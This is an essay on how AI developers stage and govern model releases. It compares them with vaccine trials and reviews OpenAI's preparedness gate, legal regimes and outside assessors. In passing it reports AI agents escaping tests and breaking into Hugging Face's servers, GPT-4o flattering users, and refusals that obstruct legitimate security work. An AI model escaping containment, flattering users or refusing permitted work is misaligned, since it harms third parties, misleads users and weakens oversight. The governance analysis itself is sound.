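When Merck developed the next vaccine, RotaTeq, it designed the main trial around the complication. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial of about 70,000 infants in 11 countries, half of whom got a placebo. Staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose to ask about symptoms, and completed the follow-up for more than 99.9 percent of the infants. By contrast, a software company running an A/B test usually sees only what people do in its product.

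Merck had set the trial monitoring board's stopping boundary in advance. If the vaccine were harmless, each new case would be equally likely to occur in either group. The board could recommend stopping once the split was so lopsided that a harmless vaccine would produce it less than 2.5 percent of the time. If all the cases were among vaccinated infants, six would have been enough to cross the boundary (a 1 in 64 chance, or 1.6 percent), but five would not (1 in 32, or 3.1 percent). A second boundary covered the week after each dose, when most of the RotaShield cases had occurred.

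Checking a boundary repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. Merck accepted this risk rather than make the boundary harder to cross, whereas LinkedIn set a stricter threshold for most of its metrics to avoid false alarms. In Merck's simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6 percent chance of crossing a boundary, and one as dangerous as RotaShield had an 85 to 91 percent chance. If the trial reached 60,000 infants without stopping and the evidence was still too weak, Merck planned to enrol another 10,000 at a time, up to 100,000, rather than treat the vaccine as safe.

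The trial found a similar risk of intussusception in both groups, but *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a 2014 editorial by Glass and Parashar, reported that RotaTeq and a rival vaccine tested on a similar scale do cause it in about 1 to 5 infants per 100,000. Establishing this took more than seven years of general use. At 1.5 per 100,000, one of the estimates for RotaTeq, the expected number of extra cases among the roughly 34,000 vaccinated infants in Merck's trial was only about half a case. Health authorities kept both vaccines because the benefit was far larger than the risk. In the United States, vaccinating one year's babies prevents about 53,000 hospital stays and causes between 45 and 213 cases of intussusception.

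Merck set the size of its trial by calculating how many infants it would need to detect the harm it feared, as in the power calculations for A/B tests. AI developers could do the same before a release. For many harms, they would find that no practical release stage is large enough to detect them, so they should not count a first week without observed harm as evidence of safety.

### Facebook and the question of consent

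For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread between friends online. It showed some users fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, and others fewer with negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction.

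Facebook's emotional contagion study drew a large outcry when it appeared in a scientific journal in June 2014, although the effect it reported was tiny. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethics review. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on consent, but was concerned that it might not have met the principles of those rules.

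In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer defends experiments of this kind and calls the usual reaction to them the "A/B illusion". She argues that if a company may give all its users version A without asking them, and may equally give them all version B, then giving half of them each version does nothing to anyone that it could not have done anyway, and it learns which is better. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and earlier studies disagreed about whether cheerful or gloomy posts did more harm. People who object to the test but accept the untested change are therefore objecting to the wrong thing. Meyer and colleagues later found this preference for untested changes in 16 surveys and similar tests, as Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) describes.

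This is a good argument for testing a chatbot update. It would have been worse if OpenAI had released its flattering version of GPT-4o to 500 million people without any A/B test. The problem was that the test measured the wrong things and OpenAI trusted it too much.

The argument is much weaker for a model with hazardous capabilities, because it depends on the premise that giving everyone version B would have been acceptable. If a general release would be wrong, the argument does not justify releasing the model to half the users, or even to 1 percent of them. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), Meyer limits her defence to low-risk tests in which the people who bear the risk also stand to benefit from the results. Where serious harm is likely enough, she thinks phased trials before release, like those for drugs, may be justified.

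She also supports outside review and telling people afterwards. Researchers can't be trusted to judge their own projects, she writes, "not because they're bad people but because they're people". OpenAI told users a good deal in its post-mortem on GPT-4o, but only after they had noticed the problem themselves.

### Conditions for an experiment on society

Asking every user for consent would not solve the problem either. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that introducing any technology with unknown effects amounts to an experiment on society. A patient in a trial mostly bears the risk alone, but an explosion at a chemical plant harms the whole neighbourhood. It may be impossible to identify everyone at risk, and if each of them had to agree, a single person could block a technology that would help millions. People also cannot give informed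 consent to unknown risks.

Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with 16 conditions. They include informing the people affected, giving them influence over the experiment, and getting approval from a democratically legitimate body. He presents them as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. Three of the conditions are directly relevant to how developers release models.

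The developer should contain risks as far as is reasonably possible. OpenAI failed to do this in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Training without internet access comes much closer to meeting this standard. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most containment and must rely on whatever it removed from the model beforehand.

A model release should also scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. GPT-2's staged release served both purposes. Releasing a model to even 1 percent of OpenAI's users would reach more than 170 times as many people as Merck's trial, so the first stage alone could do large-scale harm.

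Finally, harm should be reversible, or the people harmed should get compensation if it can't be reversed. Requiring reversibility would allow most experiments on a feed but rule out many releases of model weights. Compensation is difficult even for hosted models, because the developer has to find the victims. If a criminal uses a model to steal patients' records, it is also unclear whether the developer, the criminal or the hospital with weak security owes the patients compensation. Van de Poel wants people to settle these responsibilities before the experiment starts.

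### Where the comparison breaks down

Merck's trial tested the final formulation of its vaccine and took four years. AI models change too quickly for developers to test every version for that long. ChatGPT, for example, can change several times during one medical trial. A developer that tests only major versions, however, may miss a harmful minor update, as the GPT-4o case showed.

Merck also knew which harm to look for. Intussusception has a clear definition, and the RotaShield cases showed when it was most likely to occur. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so its developer has to look for many harms, including some that nobody has thought of.

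Early participants in a drug trial can be a fair guide to later patients because nobody chooses when a side effect appears, whereas attackers can wait until a model's trial period ends before misusing it. Attackers can also learn from a published stopping rule, and a rival or vandal might trigger one on purpose to get a model withdrawn. Medical rules offer a partial answer, since a plan can specify a temporary halt while reviewers check the evidence, as well as a final stop.

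The largest difference is in the risk to people outside the trial. In a rotavirus vaccine trial, the infant bears most of the risk, and the parents can refuse. Outsiders often benefit, because vaccinated children spread less of the virus. With a hazardous model, the user consents, but the harm may fall on a stranger, who cannot withdraw from being a possible target. Hugging Face's staff and Australian Medicare patients could not have refused to take part in OpenAI's tests, because they did not know about them.

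### Medical rules that developers could use now

These differences make a medical trial a poor template for a whole release, but several of its rules would still work.

| Medical rule | Closest practice among AI developers | What they could add now |
|---|---|---|
| Expose people in phases | Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's research, internal and external stages | A stated question that each stage has to answer |
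| Wait longer than the harm takes to appear | The gaps between GPT-2 versions | A minimum wait based on how long past harms took to detect |
| Fix stopping rules in advance | OpenAI's automatic halt when a research model reaches the internet | Similar rules for widening public access |
| Have independent experts watch the results | Outside assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic | A requirement for their written view before each wider stage |
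| Keep watching after approval | Monitoring of accounts and traffic | A shared system where victims and other outsiders can report harm |
| Obtain informed consent | OpenAI's opt-in alpha phase for some updates | Clear notice to users in tests that carry more than minimal risk |

Developers could set a minimum wait before expanding access, and write a stopping rule, without new scientific research. For a model with strong cyber abilities, the rule might be to stop expanding access after one confirmed break-in, or one jailbreak above a set severity, until independent reviewers have examined the incident. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks could supply the threshold. If a release stage had been too short or too small to reveal the harm, the developer would have to wait longer even if no harm had been reported.

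In a drug trial, one serious reaction would stop dosing, and the organisers would have to tell every site before the next dose. A similar rule might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet more than six weeks earlier.

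## Who decides whether a release widens, waits or stops

Merck's vaccine trial had a stopping rule before the first infant got a dose, and independent experts applied it. AI developers also have conditions that a model must meet before launch, but they usually write the conditions, run the tests and judge the results themselves. During 2026, governments and outside assessors gained some influence over these decisions, mostly by making requests and publishing reports.

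### OpenAI's gate, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models' ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A rollback would come too late to prevent such harms, so the checks have to come before the release.

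1. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best tools available, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They decide beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. Because attackers' methods improve, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and decides whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for more evidence first, such as tests by outside experts. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help.
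3. Staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguard works. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical one needs them during development too, and OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified what they should be.
4. The advisory group recommends release, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards insufficient and suggests changes, such as narrower access.
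5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
6. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group does some of the work of a trial's monitoring board but has much less independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but doing so after a release may be too late to prevent the harms the framework covers.

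The framework is also vague about how good the safeguards must be. Staff set a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't specify any of these marks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Merck's stopping rule, by contrast, was specific enough for anyone to check.

The gate does not cover some harms. The first version of the framework tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category on 15 April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and often needed a response from society. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Nine days after dropping the category, OpenAI began rolling out the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The old category would be very unlikely to have stopped the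 update, because its top threshold concerned a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a harmful belief.

The first test of the halt rule came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. In its framework, OpenAI had anticipated an update before any model got that far. It promised one on 18 August and released Astra 16 days later.

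The pauses at the gate delayed OpenAI's release by several weeks. But OpenAI was still working out what a Critical model required when it already had one it wanted to sell, and rules written in advance are supposed to prevent that. There was also some doubt about who was doing this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

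### What has to happen between stages

A launch gate can apply once, when a company first releases a model externally, or each time the company widens access. OpenAI's published rules are much stricter about the first release than about later expansions of access.

| Change | What OpenAI's rules require |
|---|---|
| From research to internal use | A safety review. Large-scale use of a model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against the model acting wrongly by itself |
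| From internal use to the first outside users | The six steps above |
| From vetted users to the public | A new review if the earlier report on safeguards no longer fits |
| From part of the public to all of it | No stated condition |
| From hosted use to fine-tuning or published weights | A new review |

The third row depends on which safeguards OpenAI relied on. If it judged a model safe because only trusted people had access, opening the model to everyone removes the reason for that judgement, and staff should have to start the review again. If it relied on classifiers that apply to every user, the old report may still apply. OpenAI's examples of changes that call for a new review do not include a larger audience.

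OpenAI counts widening access gradually as a safeguard in itself, and monitors for abuse as it does so. It doesn't specify a minimum wait between stages, what it must learn from each stage, or how many incidents would stop the next one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand access to Astra's strongest cyber functions once it was confident the model had "the right calibration". This may be a careful judgement, but nobody outside the company can check whether Astra has met the condition.

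OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with new laws, comes closer to a rule for later stages. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises to update its safety report if something, such as a serious incident, materially undermines the reasoning. These conditions could serve as a stopping rule if OpenAI published them before the release and agreed to stop widening access when one occurred. The framework commits OpenAI only to a new assessment and an updated report.

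Google DeepMind's policy similarly sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and the company reviews the safety case before it releases a model that has reached one. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses, because models that are very good at AI research can be dangerous even before release. Google DeepMind (2025) also described explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added another kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels", in some areas.

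Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules about when to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The third version, from February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing alone. The company now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of planned safety work. Outsiders can read more about those risks, but they have a weaker commitment to hold the company to when a report is worrying.

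### A model called "experimental"

A developer can also avoid a check by how it labels a release. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as "experimental". Paying subscribers and developers got it first, and within days anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app. Google had not published a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had held back the model card because the release was experimental. She said the company wanted feedback and would publish the card when the model became generally available, and that it had already done safety testing and red-teaming. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch and about two months before general availability.

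Doshi's explanation works for ordinary software but not for hazardous capabilities. In ordinary software, "experimental" warns users to expect faults, and they can decide whether to put up with them. But an attacker can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and the victim never saw the label. Google may well have done all the right tests, but outsiders could not check them during the first three weeks the model was available. How many people can use a model and what it lets them do are better triggers for publication than the company's label.

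### When a rival releases first

OpenAI writes in its framework that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this, and judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

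The argument for the clause is that safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that can automate break-ins. Attackers can then use that model, so OpenAI's refusals protect few people but still obstruct security engineers with legitimate requests. A rule that ignored the rival's release would mostly hamper defenders. The clause's conditions are also stricter than a plain right to match competitors, and a company that has to announce that it is weakening its safeguards will hesitate to do so.

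However, OpenAI itself judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether the extra risk is meaningful, and it gains customers if it relaxes its own safeguards. Small increases in risk also add up. If five developers each relax their safeguards because they consider a 3 percent rise in expected harm unimportant, together they raise it by about 15 percent. And because each developer has to stay only slightly more protective than its rival, the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone.

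A rival's model may also be less useful to attackers than it looks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, but running it takes more hardware than most petty criminals have, whereas using a hosted model takes only an account. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards because Kimi is available, it could give these criminals an ability they couldn't get from Kimi in practice.

The clause is therefore reasonable only if attackers can already use the ability about as easily elsewhere, and someone other than OpenAI should confirm that they can. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause alone, which was that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers carried on. That could be true, but every developer can say the same of the others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, proposes combining collective action among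 the leading companies with government intervention to keep safety work in step with capabilities. Such an agreement would address the pressure on each developer to continue because others do, whereas the clause only manages the effects of that pressure.

### What the law can require

Three sets of public rules now affect releases by the largest developers, and only the European set includes a general power to keep a model off the market.

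| Rule | Date | What it requires | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and notice of serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, but no power to block |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
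| US executive order | Signed 2 June 2026 | Nothing compulsory of developers | A voluntary early look for the government |

SB 53 gives a company's promises some legal force, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. The company still writes the framework and can change it. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that satisfies the law, but its promise to halt development of Critical models is in the Preparedness Framework. It is therefore doubtful that California could fine OpenAI for breaking that promise.

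The legal document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. The break-in at Hugging Face still fell far below both thresholds.

How a company labels a release may also affect whether SB 53 counts it as deployment. The law's definition excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. That exclusion plainly covers a contract with a testing firm. A company could try to argue that it also covers an "experimental" public release, though the argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for homework. The law's future is also uncertain, because a bipartisan draft in Congress, described by the law firm Pillsbury, would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

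The European Commission has the strongest powers, but lawyers disagree about whether they cover the tests in which OpenAI's agents caused damage. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents.

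The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks that stem from development. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has acted in the real world, although nobody meant to test it there. The companies' argument is probably strongest for the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same break-in two days after its public launch.

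If the exemption covers all such tests, the Commission could restrict a model that runs with its safeguards on, but could do nothing about the same model when its developer switches them off.

### The American order and the secret framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance before release, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*.

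The executive order on AI innovation and security directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. A model that scores above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government early access for up to 30 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

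The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, so defenders outside the government must also wait. The period may be long enough to test a model, but it is only about half the time between report and publication for a typical Mythos Preview flaw. Officials who find a dangerous ability at this stage will therefore have time to warn people, but those people often won't have time to repair their systems.

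The voluntary framework was due by 1 August (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The administration finalised it that month but had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Stan reported that the companies that had read it were the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). In October, Conner called the arrangement "de facto" licensing and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

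Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts or who makes the decision, because a small developer can't prepare for a review without knowing these things.

### GPT-5.6 and the customers Washington approved

In practice, the government had already gone further than its order. On 24 June 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that officials had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan called it the first time the US government had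 asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

OpenAI started the limited preview two days later. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, as High in cybersecurity but not Critical. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some parts of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Under its own framework, OpenAI could have released the model to the public with High safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), these include classifiers that check answers as the model writes them, and more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks.

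In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government process to become "the long-term default", because such a process kept the best tools from defenders and others. It had agreed to the arrangement because it hoped to reach wide release within weeks, and it planned to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners took part in the preview. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were involved, and described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

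CAISI's tests must have provided most of the evidence, because the preview was too small to provide much. Even if none of the 20 partners ran into a given problem, up to about 14 percent of similar organisations could still run into it. The partners, like those in Anthropic's Glasswing, also had little reason to attack the safeguards. Neither Quartz nor Axios reports what CAISI found, so outsiders can't tell whether the two weeks changed the model.

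It isn't clear who decided when OpenAI could release its preview. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was up to the companies. The official was right about the law. But two weeks before the preview, the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market, so OpenAI could hardly have treated the next request as optional.

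The denial matters because a regulator that refuses permission normally has to give reasons, and the company can appeal. Officials who only make requests don't have to explain themselves to the company that waits or to the customers they leave off the list, and it's hard to blame them if they let a dangerous model through.

The government's check also covered only harm from customers' use of the model. It vetted which customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on, but it did not cover OpenAI's own tests, in which Sol agents helped break into Hugging Face.

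### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors could see that kind of risk if they worked inside the company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

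OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more before a release than after it, because a warning published once the weights are public, or once everyone has access, can't affect the decision to release.

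Neither company has announced that assessors will have the right to stop a release. They can change a decision only by persuading the people who make it, or by publishing something that would embarrass the company if it went ahead. Assessors are still worth having, because one with an employee's access might have heard in May that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet, and asked why the tests were continuing in July.

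Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The comparison leaves out that bank examiners are effective because they report to an authority that can restrict the bank. METR can publish its findings, but no US agency has a clear duty to act on them.

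## When learning from release outweighs the risk

Whoever decides whether to widen a release has to weigh what they would learn from the next stage against the harm it could do. A simple mathematical model shows what this decision depends on, but it can't settle the decision because nobody knows the real numbers for any AI release.

### A small decision model

Let *p* be the probability that a new model carries a serious hazard. If it does, releasing the model to everyone causes a loss *L*. The developer can first run a limited stage, which causes a loss *s* if the hazard is real. This includes everything the stage sets in motion, even harm that arrives after the developer has withdrawn the model. Let *d* be the probability that the stage reveals the hazard in time to stop. If it does, the loss ends at *s*. If it doesn't, the full release goes ahead and the rest of the loss follows. The expected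 loss is

*p*[*s* + (1 − *d*)(*L* − *s*)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *d* = 0.8. Immediate full release has an expected loss of 100. If a stage with 1 percent of users causes 1 percent of the loss, *s* is 10 and the expected loss falls to 20.8. But if a stage of the same size includes a few capable attackers who cause half of the loss, *s* is 500 and the expected loss is 60.

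Compared with immediate full release, the stage reduces the expected loss by *pd*(*L* − *s*). The reduction is zero if the stage can't detect the hazard (*d* = 0) or if the first stage does all the damage (*s* = *L*). The second case roughly applies when a developer starts by publishing the weights.

Releasing a model also has benefits, and waiting delays them. Let a full release be worth 50 to its users, and let the delay cost 5. A stage that finds the hazard ends the benefits too, which happens 8 percent of the time, so the expected benefit of a staged release is 0.92 × 50 − 5, or 41. (This ignores the small benefit to users during the stage itself.)

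| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Stage that causes 1% of the loss | 41 | 20.8 | +20.2 |
| Stage in which attackers cause half the loss | 41 | 60 | −19 |
| Withholding the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these numbers, withholding the model is better than a first stage that includes attackers. A stage is better than withholding only if it causes less than about 26 percent of the total loss. Even the safer stage, with *s* at 10, must detect the hazard at least 59 percent of the time to be worthwhile. If the benefit of release rose to 150, the stage would be worthwhile even with attackers in it.

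Immediate release is better when the possible loss is small. If *L* were 20 instead of 1,000, a stage could save at most 1.6, and the delay would still lose 5. A company changing the colour of a button is in this position, and a company changing a feed often is too.

A stage can end without incident and still not justify widening the release. With *d* at 0.8, a clean result cuts the probability of a hazard from 10 percent to about 2 percent, but with *d* at 0.2, as in the safer stage, the probability falls only to about 8 percent. Widening would then have an expected loss of 81 against a benefit of 50, so the developer should stop.

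The best choice also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the developer gets all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the losses. For the developer, immediate full release is worth 40, the safer stage about 39 and the stage with attackers 35. The developer would therefore release to everyone at once, even when withholding the model would be best for society.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reach a similar result with a more detailed model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their developer can test its AI model on some users before a general release, but it chooses a larger test group than a social planner would because it ignores most of the harm to other people and, they assume, is more optimistic than society. Taxing the harm doesn't reliably correct this, because the regulator can't see what the developer believes about the risks. They propose that the regulator decide whether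 the AI model needs a limited test first, and then use the results to decide whether the developer may release it.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

The decision model treats withholding as final, but a developer can also wait, learn more and release later. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about wilderness worked out the value of waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the classic paper, and *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates its argument in a two-period model.

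Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide later, and can't undo the dam once it's built. Building now brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the dam brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.6, or a loss of 100 with probability 0.4, perhaps because a plant that grew only in that valley would have made a valuable medicine. The second period is worth 20 on average. Building now is therefore worth 30 and building later is worth 20, so an official who compares only these averages builds now.

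Now suppose botanists will have studied the plant by the second period. An official who waits can then choose to build only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100, or 60, twice as much as building at once. The gain from being able to use the news, 60 − 20 = 40, is the quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the calculation uses averages.

An irreversible act can still be the better choice under this argument. If the first-period gain were 50 instead of 10, building now would be worth 70, more than waiting. The argument also doesn't support every delay. According to the OECD, the calculation requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A developer that postpones publishing a model's weights but runs no new tests therefore gains no learning benefit from the delay.

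A developer can withdraw hosted access to a model but cannot take back published weights, although users may keep what they have already obtained through hosted access. A developer that expects to learn much more about a model in the next few months should therefore want a larger benefit before publishing the weights than before offering hosted access.

In the dam example, the botanists learn about the plant without anyone building a dam. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, the information comes only from going ahead, which strengthens the case for at least some development. They give the example of oil off the California coast. Confirming that a field holds enough oil requires exploratory wells, but biologists can study what a spill would do to wildlife without any drilling. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most questions about environmental damage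 could likewise be studied without development. They also pointed out that when learning does require development, the amount matters, because one well may be enough.

### Whether people learn about AI by using it

Two economics papers on AI give different advice largely because of this distinction. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for slow adoption. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so more sectors should switch, beginning with those that could do the least harm.

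In their illustration, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it. By Bayes' rule, 20 quiet years reduce the 20 percent to about 8 percent, and 40 quiet years to about 3 percent. The best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. (The old one improves by 2 percent.)

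A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and when most of the gains lie in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. This result holds only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces in value. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to switch sooner. The figures of 40 and 60 years aren't forecasts, because Acemoglu and Lensman could not measure several of the numbers behind them.

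Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that the advice depends on how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his own model, people learn by doing. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so nobody learns anything without adoption.

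Suppose AI brings a benefit *b* of 1 in each period but, if it is harmful, also does harm *h* of 5. The probability of harm is 30 percent, and a gain in the second period counts for *δ* = 0.9 of a gain in the first. Adopting AI everywhere has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 5, or −0.5, in the first period. But it also reveals the truth. With probability 0.7 AI is safe and the second period brings a benefit, worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today. With probability 0.3 people find the harm and stop. The total is +0.13, so adoption is worth a loss at first. In general, full adoption pays if

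*p* ≤ (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*h* + *δb*)

which here is about 32 percent. Without any learning, the limit would be 20 percent. (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the derivation gives a plus.)

This depends on being able to stop using AI that turns out to be harmful. If adoption were irreversible, harmful AI would keep doing harm in the second period, and the same decision would be worth −0.95. Gans compares each case with one in which nobody can learn. An optimist here is someone who expects AI to do more good than harm on average.

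| | People can reverse adoption | People can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| They learn by using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may need to speed up |
| They learn in the lab | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should change nothing |

In the irreversible case, the chance to learn may lead a pessimist to adopt AI faster, because it can make trying a little worthwhile for someone who would otherwise not adopt AI at all.

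The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both recommend that optimists be cautious when adoption is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn but say it may also raise the risk, and they leave both possibilities to later work. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats rather than catastrophes.

Developers can find some hazards of AI models by testing before release, but others emerge only through wide use. Anthropic learned from its own tests, without a public release, that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws. Nobody could have learned in a laboratory how hundreds of millions of people would come to depend on GPT-4o. Gans makes a similar point about schools, where a short test may show that AI makes assessment harder but not how students and teachers will adapt over several years.

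In both models, an absence of reported harm also counts as evidence of safety, which is reasonable when harm occurs by chance but not when attackers can wait for a wider release.

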